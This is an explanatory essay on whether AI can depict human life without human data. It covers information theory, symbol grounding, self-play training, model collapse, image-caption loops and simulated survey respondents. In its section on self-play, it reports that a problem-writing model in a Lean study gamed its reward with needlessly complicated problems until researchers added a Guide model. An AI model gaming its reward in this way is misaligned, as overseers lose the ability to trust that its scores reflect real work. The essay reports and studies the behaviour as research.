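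Code review records could provide the most direct evidence of how much Claude still depends on human reviewers. If reviewers approve nearly all of its code unchanged, checking mostly adds delay, and a company could safely do less of it. If they often find serious faults, Claude still needs them for part of the work. AI companies already have these records, but *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies.

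## Whether a machine could describe human life without learning from people

In mathematics and chess, the rules alone determine what is correct, so a machine can make discoveries by reasoning or practice. But most facts about human society could have been different. The British drive on the left and the French on the right, and nobody could have deduced that from logic or physics. A machine can learn such facts only from evidence of what people have done, however well it reasons.

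### The information argument

Information theory gives a precise version of this argument. Let W be the state of the world, such as how each household in a town voted. D is all the data a machine has, and O is its output. If O depends on W only through D, then

I(W; O) ≤ I(W; D)

This is the data-processing inequality. I(W; D), the mutual information between W and D, is the average number of bits of uncertainty about W that the data remove. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Even if the machine calculates for a century or generates billions of pages of synthetic data, its output can't contain more information about the town than the original data did. If nothing in the data depends on the town, I(W; D) is zero.

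Suppose ten households on a street in the river town with the closed mill each cast one vote, and each is equally likely to choose either of two parties, independently of the others. There are 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely patterns, so the uncertainty is 10 bits. Without any record of the street, a guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being completely right and gets five households right on average, whether a child or a superintelligence makes it.

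Now suppose the machine learns that seven of the ten voted for the first party. Only 120 patterns fit, so the uncertainty falls to about 6.9 bits. If the machine guesses the first party for every household, it will get seven right. But however much it computes, its chance of guessing the whole pattern correctly is at most 1 in 120.

Even the assumption of two equally popular parties needs evidence. A machine with no data on people would not know that the town held elections. Language models told to answer as particular voters can do better than chance, but only because they have learned from records of similar people.

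Reasoning alone reveals some things about societies. For instance, a machine could prove that three voters can produce a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but it could not work out whether this has ever happened in the Danish parliament.

Even a machine that simulated human history from the laws of physics would need data about the starting conditions. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the idea that a large enough computer could in principle reproduce the processes that generate natural data. But the simulation would lead to this planet's history only if its starting conditions were accurate enough. Without that data, the machine would produce possible societies and have no way of telling which one was real.

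Finzi and colleagues also show how the inequality can mislead. Applied strictly, it implies that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself, learned almost nothing, because the rules and the learning method already determined the result. Yet AlphaZero plays better than any person. They attribute this mismatch to classical information theory's assumption of an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see every consequence of the rules at once. An observer with limited computing power can gain usable structure by calculating, and "epiplexity" is their term for the amount of that structure.

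In one experiment, researchers trained language models on patterns that simple rules produce in a row of 64 cells. The models learned one rule's patterns almost immediately and made no progress on a second rule's patterns, which looked random. They kept improving on a third rule's patterns as they used more compute, because those patterns contained structure that took more computation to find.

This explains how a machine can find new mathematics without new data, but it doesn't justify the guess about the street. AlphaZero could discover strong chess openings because the rules of the game determine which ones are strong. No number of practice games would have revealed that Bobby Fischer beat Boris Spassky in 1972, because that result doesn't follow from the rules.

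### What the argument leaves open

D can be any kind of data, so a machine might learn about people from sensors without reading anything they wrote. Yann LeCun's proposal for learning from video, which Meta AI published, is modeled on babies, who learn largely by watching. His system would make predictions at several levels of detail. On seeing a cook start to make crêpes, it could predict that flour, milk and eggs come next without predicting the exact path of the cook's hands. Trained on enough footage, such a system might describe how people cook or commute without any human text. It would still depend on recorded observation of people, and it would miss a good deal, such as how people filmed entering a polling station voted.

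A machine might also learn far more from sparse evidence than people do. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a Bronze Age Greek script, in 1952, half a century after archaeologists began finding large numbers of tablets written in it. Most of the information he needed had been available to others. There is a limit to what anyone can extract from data, but people may usually be well below it. A better analyst might infer a family's size and working hours from its electricity meter, if it had learned from other households how these relate to electricity use. In some cases, however, people are already close to the limit. A random sample of 1,000 voters has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and a better analyst can't shrink it much without other relevant data.

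Finally, a machine could invent its own concepts to describe facts that people have recorded. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a simple rule switches the cells of a grid on and off. An observer who can't calculate every step can still make predictions by recognising recurring shapes that aren't part of the rule, such as "gliders", and learning how they move and collide. Economists similarly devised gross domestic product to summarise countless transactions. A machine might find categories of family or work that predict people's lives better than the usual ones.

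### Symbol grounding and the octopus

Text contains information about the world, but some researchers doubt that a system trained only on text can connect words to the things they refer to. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compares the task to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. He argues that a learner must first tie some basic words to categories it can recognise through the senses, and can then learn most other words from text. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a striped horse, and then identify the first zebra they see.

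Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns of the messages well enough to cut the cable and answer in one person's place. It can handle small talk, but when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it does not know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate, and conclude that a system trained only on the words cannot learn it.

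Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. If so, researchers would have to examine a model's internal states to find out whether it has captured meaning, because its training data can't settle the matter. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on the philosophical view that a word refers to something through its history of use. A person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because other people have used the word for elms. A model that learned the word from those people might refer to elms in the same way.

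The octopus's ignorance of bears is weaker evidence against current models than it was in 2020. The octopus only overheard two people chatting, whereas a model trains on wildlife guides and accounts of bear attacks, and many models also train on images. Bender and Koller could still say that good advice about bears shows only skill with words, but that may not matter for a depiction. Esposito argues in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* that algorithms can take part in communication without understanding it, because readers use the output to form their own thoughts. An account of the river town could therefore inform its readers even if the machine understood none of it. The account would still have to be accurate about unfamiliar cases, and researchers can test whether a model's internal states are good enough for that.

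### Looking inside the models

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move in Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. They trained it only on lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", from 20 million games of random legal play. They gave it no rules or picture of the board, but almost all the moves it predicted were legal.

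The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate program that predicts a fact from a network's internal activity. The probe got the state of a square wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when used on an untrained network. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity to represent a board with one disc's colour changed. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that it was using an internal representation of the board.

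A system trained only on sequences of symbols had thus reconstructed the situation they described, contrary to what the octopus story suggests. But the moves of an Othello game completely determine the position, while most of what happens in a town cannot be worked out from articles about it.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures and works. They found that simple probes could estimate where the places were and when the people had lived or the works had appeared. The probes did well on cities around the world but much worse on locations within New York City. They were also less accurate when their own training examples left out a whole country.

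Such maps don't require a very sophisticated model. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed in 2009 that word patterns in newspapers were enough to reconstruct the rough layout of the 50 largest American cities, because writers tend to mention nearby cities in similar contexts. The map in Llama 2 may partly reflect how people write about places, though it still contains information about the places themselves.

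In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether such internal pictures are coherent. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. If two routes end at the same corner with the same destination ahead, a network with a proper map should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes end at different corners, it should treat them differently. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but they did badly on these tests. The maps the researchers reconstructed from the networks' output included streets that don't exist, some passing over other streets. Vafa told MIT News that closing 1% of streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

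Networks trained on random journeys or random Othello games formed more coherent pictures of the map or the game than networks trained on efficient routes or championship games. Skilled players rarely make bad moves, so their games include fewer of the moves the rules allow. Human records of ordinary life probably have a similar gap, since they cover what people usually do much better than what they could do.

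In a 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but when the researchers trained it further to calculate the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. Accurate prediction had not led it to the simpler concept that explains the orbits. The result comes from one network, but it is a reason to doubt that a model trained to predict social data will automatically find better concepts for society.

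### Transmitting culture or learning from experience

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that people should stop thinking of large models as developing minds. They compare the models to writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned, and to markets and bureaucracies, which condense information about society into usable summaries such as prices and statistics. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, calls language models a new form of information retrieval.

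The view has a testable implication. *AI as social technology*, a later statement of it, explains that training a model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better ones in common situations. Suppose the closure of a mill still shapes local life in 90 of 100 former mill towns. A model that knows nothing else about the towns will make the fewest mistakes by saying this is true of all 100. It will be right about 90 of them and wrong about the 10 unusual ones.

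This description fits the machine-written portrait of the river town very well, but it fits some newer systems less well because they also learn by trial and error on tasks that software can check. If OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts prove correct, retrieval poorly describes how the model produced them. Vallor, in *Artificial Intelligence and Humanity's Future*, would answer that people still decide whether a surprising result is an achievement or a mistake. In mathematics, people now rely on the proof checker Lean for part of that decision. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle investigate the world for itself, since human brains do, but thought in 2025 that existing systems were very far from doing so.

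In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who helped create AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, say this transition is imminent. They argue that imitating people can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because new discoveries are by definition missing from human data. Imitation also passes on mistakes. A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and people got past such ideas only by testing them against the world. They warn that without such testing, an AI becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

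Their alternative is an agent that learns over months or years from the results of its own actions. Its rewards would come from measured effects, so it would be rewarded for a cake recipe when someone ate the cake and liked it, rather than when an expert approved the recipe. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

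Experience in this sense can include people. Silver and Sutton write in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns only from experience but much of that experience involves humans. The rewards they list include income, exam results and social media likes, all of which record what people do. Their method would replace human writing and expert ratings, but would still rely heavily on observing people.

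Learning by trial and error would also be slow for studying society. AlphaProof could make millions of attempts because software checked each one quickly. An agent studying how a tax affects family size would have to wait for people to have children, and no one would let it run millions of such experiments.

Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue this approach. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. In a statement in Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, the company promises a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience "without relying on human data". That is plausible for mathematics or motor skills, but if "all knowledge" includes who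 lives in the river town and what they think of the mill, the superlearner will have to encounter those people or some record of them.

### Whether superiority would bring independence

An AI that was better than people at every task would still need data about people to describe them accurately. It could interview people, read archives, choose what to report and check the result, which might leave journalists, statisticians and editors with nothing to contribute. The people it describes would still contribute, because the facts are about their lives.

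This dependence would not disqualify a machine as HLMI, because people cannot know how a street voted either if nobody recorded it. A machine could write a more moving account of somebody's childhood than that person could, but it would not be first-hand testimony, so the definition arguably excludes this task for the same reason it excludes jury service.

A machine could replace some human writing with its own observations. But much of the past survives only in letters, parish registers and other documents, and people's beliefs are hard to discover without listening to what they say. A machine that ignored all human language would therefore describe people less accurately than one that used it. More intelligent machines would be better at using these sources, which is a reason to expect them to keep doing so.

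The main exception is facts that machines themselves bring about. An AI system that allocated every flat in a city would have a record of who had been given which flat without conducting a survey, because its own decisions would have settled the matter. It would still have to observe people to find out whether they had moved in. The data-processing inequality would not apply to the allocations, since information would flow from the machine to the world. The more of human life machines controlled, the more of it they could describe without learning from people.

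## Experiments that take human data and human choice away

Researchers have removed human examples, and sometimes human-written tasks, from training to see what a machine can still learn. This has worked best in games, mathematics and programming, where software can check answers.

### Learning Go from the rules

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games. David Silver and colleagues trained its successor, AlphaGo Zero, without human games and described it in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). AlphaZero, a more general version, also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

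AlphaZero starts with a neural network whose parameters are random. For any board position, the network gives a probability for each move and a value, *v*, between −1 and 1, which estimates who will win. Before each move, the program explores 800 possible continuations and concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions. It then tends to play the moves it explored most. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training changes the network to reduce

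(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the probability the network gave to move *a* and π(a) is the share of the search spent on it. (The full formula also has a small term that discourages large parameters.) If the network valued a position at 0.2 and that player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second term moves the network's first guess closer to the result of the search, so the next search starts from better guesses.

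At first both sides play randomly, but even a random game has a winner, and the program can learn from that result. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. It rediscovered many standard human sequences and came to prefer some that people had not used. It learned the ladder only late in training, although this is one of the first tactics human beginners learn.

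Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. That network was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which had never seen people play, was much better at winning and surpassed human players.

People still supplied the rules and designed the network and the search.

### Language models that set their own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent programming problems and then solve them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might reverse a list and remove repeats, which turns 3, 1, 3 into 3, 1. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program from examples. Python runs the code to find the correct answer, so nobody has to write an answer key.

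The model receives a reward for each correct solution. For proposing a problem, it receives 1 − r, where r is its success rate on that problem, but it receives nothing if it never or always solves the problem. Proposing a problem it solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75, and the highest rewards go to problems it can solve but rarely does.

This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%, and on programming tests from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems people had selected. The mathematics score rose even though all the problems the model made for itself were about code.

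"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. The gains also depended heavily on the starting model. The same method added 10.2 points to the combined score of the coding model but only 3.2 to that of Llama 3.1, a general model of similar size. Zhao and colleagues also wrote the prompts, chose the three types of problem and banned Python packages that could do damage. They supplied one example program, which returned its input, though they say the model could have started without it.

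Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed Python as well. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and another, the Solver, answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is right. If a share p of the answers agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|

less a penalty for repeating itself. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains on problems where between three and seven of the ten answers agreed.

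R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 42.6% to 49.1% in three rounds. Training on human-labelled problems instead gave 49.0%, and using R-Zero first and human labels afterwards gave 51.3%. But in a fourth round, R-Zero's score fell to 46.5%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round.

The labels had become less accurate, with 79% matching GPT-4o's answers in the first round and 63% in the third. As the problems became harder, the Solver's most common answer was wrong more often, and the next round of training rewarded those mistakes. This probably doesn't fully explain the decline, but it shows the danger of using agreement as a substitute for correctness.

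### Keeping the loop going

The method has since spread to other tasks. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models to reason about images by having one model write code that draws the images. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents without a set of human-written questions, though the agents still need documents to search.

Much of the work in 2026 has examined why these loops stall. *R-Diverse* (2026) finds that a model can appear to vary its problems while repeating itself. It may avoid repetition within one batch but return to the same kinds of problems in later batches, or change the wording while testing the same skill. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that many loops level off or collapse after a few rounds, and argues that a loop with no outside data has a finite amount of information to learn from.

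In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied much longer runs on proofs in Lean. The model writing the problems learned to earn rewards with needlessly complicated ones, and eventually more than 80% of its problems ended in alternatives joined by "or". The researchers added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scored each problem for clarity and for how much it might help with an unsolved target problem.

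With the Guide, a 7-billion-parameter model kept improving for 200 rounds of training. By then it had solved more of the target problems than a 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts per problem. This comparison favors the small model, which had trained on the same problems throughout and made millions of attempts. The better evidence for the method is that it solved more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning did from the same starting model.

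The Guide also reintroduced human choice. Bailey and colleagues checked the problems from a long test run for flaws, then rewrote the Guide's instructions so that it would give problems with those flaws lower scores. The 3,323 target problems came mostly from collections of school and university mathematics.

### Why there is no checker for human life

To check whether 40% of workers in the river town commute to the city, somebody has to count them or an instrument has to record them. A program like Lean can't settle the claim because checking it requires observing people.

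Software could catch a portrait of the town whose age groups add up to 104%, or in which a woman is younger than her daughter, but it would miss a consistent portrait of an imaginary town. R-Zero's vote has the same weakness. If seven of the model's ten attempts give "40%", the vote treats 40% as correct, though all seven may come from the same assumption about mill towns. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on objectively verifiable answers and would be difficult to use for creative writing or dialogue.

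Even with complete records, two residents could agree on all the facts in a portrait and still disagree about whether it was fair to the town, so a checker would have to adopt somebody's standard of fairness.

In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train models on open-ended tasks such as advice and writing without a checker. One model writes a request and a hint, and another answers with and without the hint. The first model's reward depends on how much the hint lowers the probability of the answer the second model gave without it. A typical score of 0.05 means the hint made each token of that answer about 5% less likely. Training then teaches the second model to favour the answers it gave with hints.

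After two rounds, the average score rose from 34.0% to 35.4% for one model and from 42.8% to 43.9% for another. These gains are small, and the first model's chat score fell slightly. The tests covered mathematics, following instructions and general conversation, so they don't show whether the models became more accurate about people. The method wouldn't ensure that accuracy, because a false hint that the mill closed after a flood could change an answer as much as a true one that it lost its main customer.

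| System | What decides whether an answer is good | Main human inputs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game | Rules, design of the network and search |
| Absolute Zero | Python | Pretraining text and code, prompts, types of problem |
| R-Zero | A vote among the model's own answers | Pretraining text, prompts, choice of mathematics |
| Self-play with a Guide | Lean | Pretraining text, target problems, the Guide's instructions |
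| G-Zero | No check; the effect of a hint takes its place | Pretraining text, a list of task types, filters for bad answers |

### Model collapse

Training a model on its own output without a reliable check can make it steadily worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They further trained Meta's OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles and had it generate new text. They then trained the next generation of the model on that text and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

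Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages. The model first loses rare material, which is easy to miss because its typical output still looks normal. Later, its output has little variety or resemblance to the original data. When they kept 10% of the original articles in every generation's training data, the language model deteriorated only slightly.

A bell curve shows the simplest form of collapse. Draw 100 values from the curve and fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those values most probable. Then draw the next 100 values from the new curve. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance, a measure of spread, as

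s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the n values. On average, this estimate is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n, because the values lie closer to their own average than to the true one. After *t* generations, the expected variance is

(1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With n = 100, it falls by 1% a generation, and after 100 generations it is about 37% of the original (0.99^100 = 0.37).

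The median run keeps only about 13% of its original variance, which is below the average because a few runs with unusually large variance raise the average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, but the median run still falls to about 36%. The centre of the curve also drifts. If the original curve described commuting times with a standard deviation of ten minutes, the average commute would typically be off by about eight minutes after 100 generations.

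Small groups can disappear in a single generation. If 1% of the town's workers travel by boat, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. A model that copies the proportions in a sample without boat travelers will put boat travel at zero, and no later generation can bring it back.

Sampling error matters much less with more data. With 10,000 values in each generation, the curve would keep 99% of its expected variance after 100 generations. But even a huge collection of text may mention a particular village or illness only a few times, so rare subjects remain vulnerable. Models also make other errors. For example, many favour likely words when generating text, which reduces variety even when the training set is large.

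### How much human data is enough

Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment replaced each generation's training data with the previous generation's output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues object that this is unrealistic because developers can keep old data and add synthetic data to it. They tested this with small language models and with generators of molecules and faces. Performance got worse when synthetic data replaced the original data but stayed stable when the two accumulated.

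The bell curve shows why. Suppose each new curve is fitted to the original 100 values plus all the synthetic values so far. In generation *t*, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of only

1 − 1/(100 t²)

because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. These losses become small so quickly that the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original, however many generations follow.

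If developers can't keep all the old data, they could add fresh human data each time. Suppose a share f of the n values in each generation are new measurements of people and the rest come from the latest curve. The expected variance then settles at

1 − 1 / (1 − f + n f (2 − f))

of the original. With ten fresh values in every 100, that is 95%. With one in 100, it is 66%, and with none it is zero.

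Research on more complicated models has not produced a single safe proportion of human data. Daniel Barzilai and Ohad Shamir, in *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), prove that maximum likelihood can avoid collapse even as human data become a vanishing share of an accumulating data set. Their proof requires some technical conditions, without which collapse can happen very quickly even if the original data remain. Hengzhi He and colleagues, in *Golden Ratio Weighting Prevents Model Collapse* (2025), find that when fresh human data are combined with synthetic data, the best weight for the human data is about 0.62 in some cases.

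*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, finds that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This need not contradict the reassuring results, because a model that stops improving may still be good, whereas Shumailov's models became useless. How much human data is enough therefore depends on whether developers want to prevent a breakdown or get the full benefit of a larger data set.

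Selecting good synthetic data also helps. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes research that found self-play normally collapses unless something both controls what enters the training set and ties the reward to reality. A proof checker can do much of both jobs in mathematics, but for a description of a town, these jobs would require facts about the town.

These replies show that developers can manage model collapse by keeping human data, so they offer little support for the idea that AI can depict the human world without it. The data they keep also go out of date. A model trained on every article about the town up to 2020 might depict the full variety of that year's commuters but omit the mill's later reopening.

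### Loops of pictures and descriptions

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) removed human choice from the use of models rather than from their training. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, drew a picture from a sentence. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and the generator drew the next picture from that description. This continued for 100 rounds. The models' parameters never changed, so this process is different from model collapse.

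The researchers began with 100 varied scenes written by another language model. They ran each one at seven settings of LLaVA's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, making 700 runs. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents during a fragile peace deal. The early pictures showed a man who might be a politician in front of a newspaper. Later ones showed people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room with nothing political in it.

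The amount of change between rounds levelled off after about 20 rounds. Higher temperatures made successive descriptions vary more, but the runs still ended in similar kinds of scene. The researchers grouped the final descriptions into 12 clusters, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial rooms and cities at night. They call the result "visual elevator music".

The number 12 is inexact. The clustering method divides the data into however many groups the researchers request, and they chose the number beyond which extra groups added little. At single temperatures the best number was between 14 and 20, but it fell to 12 when they combined all 700 runs. They interpret this as evidence that runs at different temperatures end in the same kinds of scenes, but it may also show that the method is imprecise. Some clusters are broad, such as the one that combines landscapes and animals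 in dramatic light. The study gives good evidence that the loops drift towards familiar scenes, but its claim that all runs became "nearly identical" is too strong.

Hintze and colleagues then tested all 16 combinations of four image generators and four describing models, with 40 runs each. These runs also converged on common scenes, which differed slightly between pairs. The describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed between rounds, and the image generator for 0.2%.

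They extended some runs to 1,000 rounds. The picture from round 100 seemed to keep returning, but they saw occasional jumps from one type of scene to another. They didn't analyse these long runs systematically, so it is unclear whether a run settles on one type of scene permanently or only stays there for a long time.

The short descriptions are probably one cause of the drift. Fifty words can't record everything in a picture, so the generator fills in the rest, and tends to add what was common in its training images. Once a description omits the newspaper, nothing in the loop can restore it. The instructions may have influenced the scenes too, since the researchers told LLaVA to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms", which could easily encourage storms and dramatic lighting. Nobody intervened during a run, but human choices remained in the instructions, the word limit and the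 training images.

People drift in a similar way. In experiments that Frederic Bartlett published in 1932, each participant retold a story or redrew a picture from the previous participant's version, and the stories and pictures moved towards what participants already expected. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that machines are less creative than people. Hintze and colleagues did not give people the same task, so their study can't show whether people or machines would drift faster.

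### Newer models and selection

The models in these loops date from 2022 to 2024, and better ones might drift more slowly. If a description recorded every detail and the generator followed it perfectly, the picture would never change. That would prevent the convergence without making the loop any more inventive.

The drift also depends on the subject. In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), similar loops started from images in six categories. From the tenth round, fewer than 40% of the pictures in the toilet category still contained a toilet. Fire hydrants showed a similar decline, but people, elephants, trains and apples did not. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), which used pictures of people expressing emotions, successive images were generally very similar from the second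 round. Loops can therefore settle quickly, but they could settle on either an accurate picture or a stereotype.

Some evidence suggests that newer image generators also favour familiar motifs. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 drew "marriage" three times, and wedding rings and hearts recurred. For "freedom", it repeatedly drew open arms or released birds. Other models produced different images. The test used only three pictures per word and did not involve a loop, so it doesn't show where a loop with GPT-Image-2 would end.

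A selection step could prevent convergence more directly. Hintze and colleagues used one to prepare their starting scenes. A program repeatedly generated a new scene and used it to replace the scene most like the others if the new one was more distinctive. Over 2,000 steps the scenes became more varied, with their average distance from their nearest neighbours rising from 0.63 to 0.75. No person chose between scenes, although people had designed the measure of distance. The researchers didn't use such a step inside the picture loops, so they didn't test whether it would have kept those varied too.

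*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeats Picbreeder with AI models in place of people. On the original website, people chose images they liked and the software bred new ones from them. In the new version, models that can interpret images make the choices. Instructions set their tastes, such as to prefer pictures that evoke campfire smoke or to look for a representation of jealousy. Such a system doesn't need a person to make each choice, but ideas like jealousy still come from human language.

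Variety also doesn't make a depiction accurate. A program that looks for novelty might select a portrait of a river town that wrongly includes a volcano over a correct one that resembles portraits of neighbouring towns.

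## Experiments with simulated people and societies

A simulated respondent is a language model told to answer or act as a particular person or type of person. Researchers can compare its answers with those of the person it imitates, which tests AI's ability to depict people more directly than a game or a loop of pictures does. They can also control how much information the model receives from that person and measure how this affects the accuracy of its answers.

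### How a simulated person works

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) put 25 simulated residents in Smallville, a small town in a video game. The researchers wrote an initial paragraph describing each resident, such as John Lin, a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves his family and discusses local politics with a colleague. ChatGPT then produced everything the residents did and said. The model could not take in days of experience at once, so the researchers built software around it to handle memory, reflection and planning.

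The software keeps a list of everything a resident observes, in sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty." Before each action it chooses which memories to give the model by calculating

score = recency + importance + relevance

with each part rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the memory, so an unused memory keeps 89% of its recency after a day and 43% after a week. ChatGPT rates importance from 1 to 10, and gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone out on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation.

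Two or three times a day, in a step called reflection, the model receives the latest 100 memories and writes general conclusions from them, which are added to the list. Without reflection, a student called Klaus says he would most like to spend an hour with the neighbour he passes most often, but with it he chooses Maria, who shares his enthusiasm for research. For planning, the model outlines a resident's day and then divides it into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus eats lunch at noon and again at 12.30 and one.

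The researchers made one resident, Isabella, intend to hold a Valentine's Day party. Within two game days, 12 others had heard about it, and five of them came. News that a resident called Sam was running for mayor spread from him to seven others. The researchers searched the residents' memory lists and confirmed that everyone who claimed to know either piece of news had actually heard it.

A hundred people then ranked the residents' answers to interview questions by how believable they were. The full system's answers ranked above those from versions without reflection, planning or memory, and above those that paid workers had written in character. The researchers could measure only believability, because there was no real Smallville to compare with. Some of the behaviour was odd. Residents walked into an occupied bathroom, and Isabella almost never turned down a suggestion for her party,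 even one for a professional networking event.

### A thousand interviewed Americans

Joon Sung Park also led the best-known test of simulated people against real people, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI system interviewed each of them by voice for about two hours, starting with their life story. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

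The researchers have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. The model received some information about each participant and had to predict that person's answers to 150 survey questions. The researchers withheld those answers and removed questions that closely resembled ones in the interview.

People don't always repeat their own answers. In this study they agreed with themselves 79.5% of the time after two weeks, so Park and colleagues use that figure as a benchmark. Dividing a simulation's accuracy by it gives a scaled accuracy, which is the source of headlines about simulations that are "85% accurate". The scaled figure makes weak predictions look strong, because giving every person the sample's most common answer already scores 75%. A more informative calculation asks how far a simulation gets from that crude guess towards people's own consistency:

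(accuracy − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3)

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Divided by people's own consistency | Progress from the crude guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; everyone gets the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

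A leading model given someone's age, sex, race and politics therefore predicted their answers almost no better than if it had guessed the most common answer. Adding the interview raised accuracy by nine percentage points, and adding survey answers raised it by three more. The first version of the study used GPT-4o and reported a scaled accuracy of 85% with interviews. So two years of better models seem to have raised accuracy much less than the interviews did, although the two versions may not count exactly the same questions.

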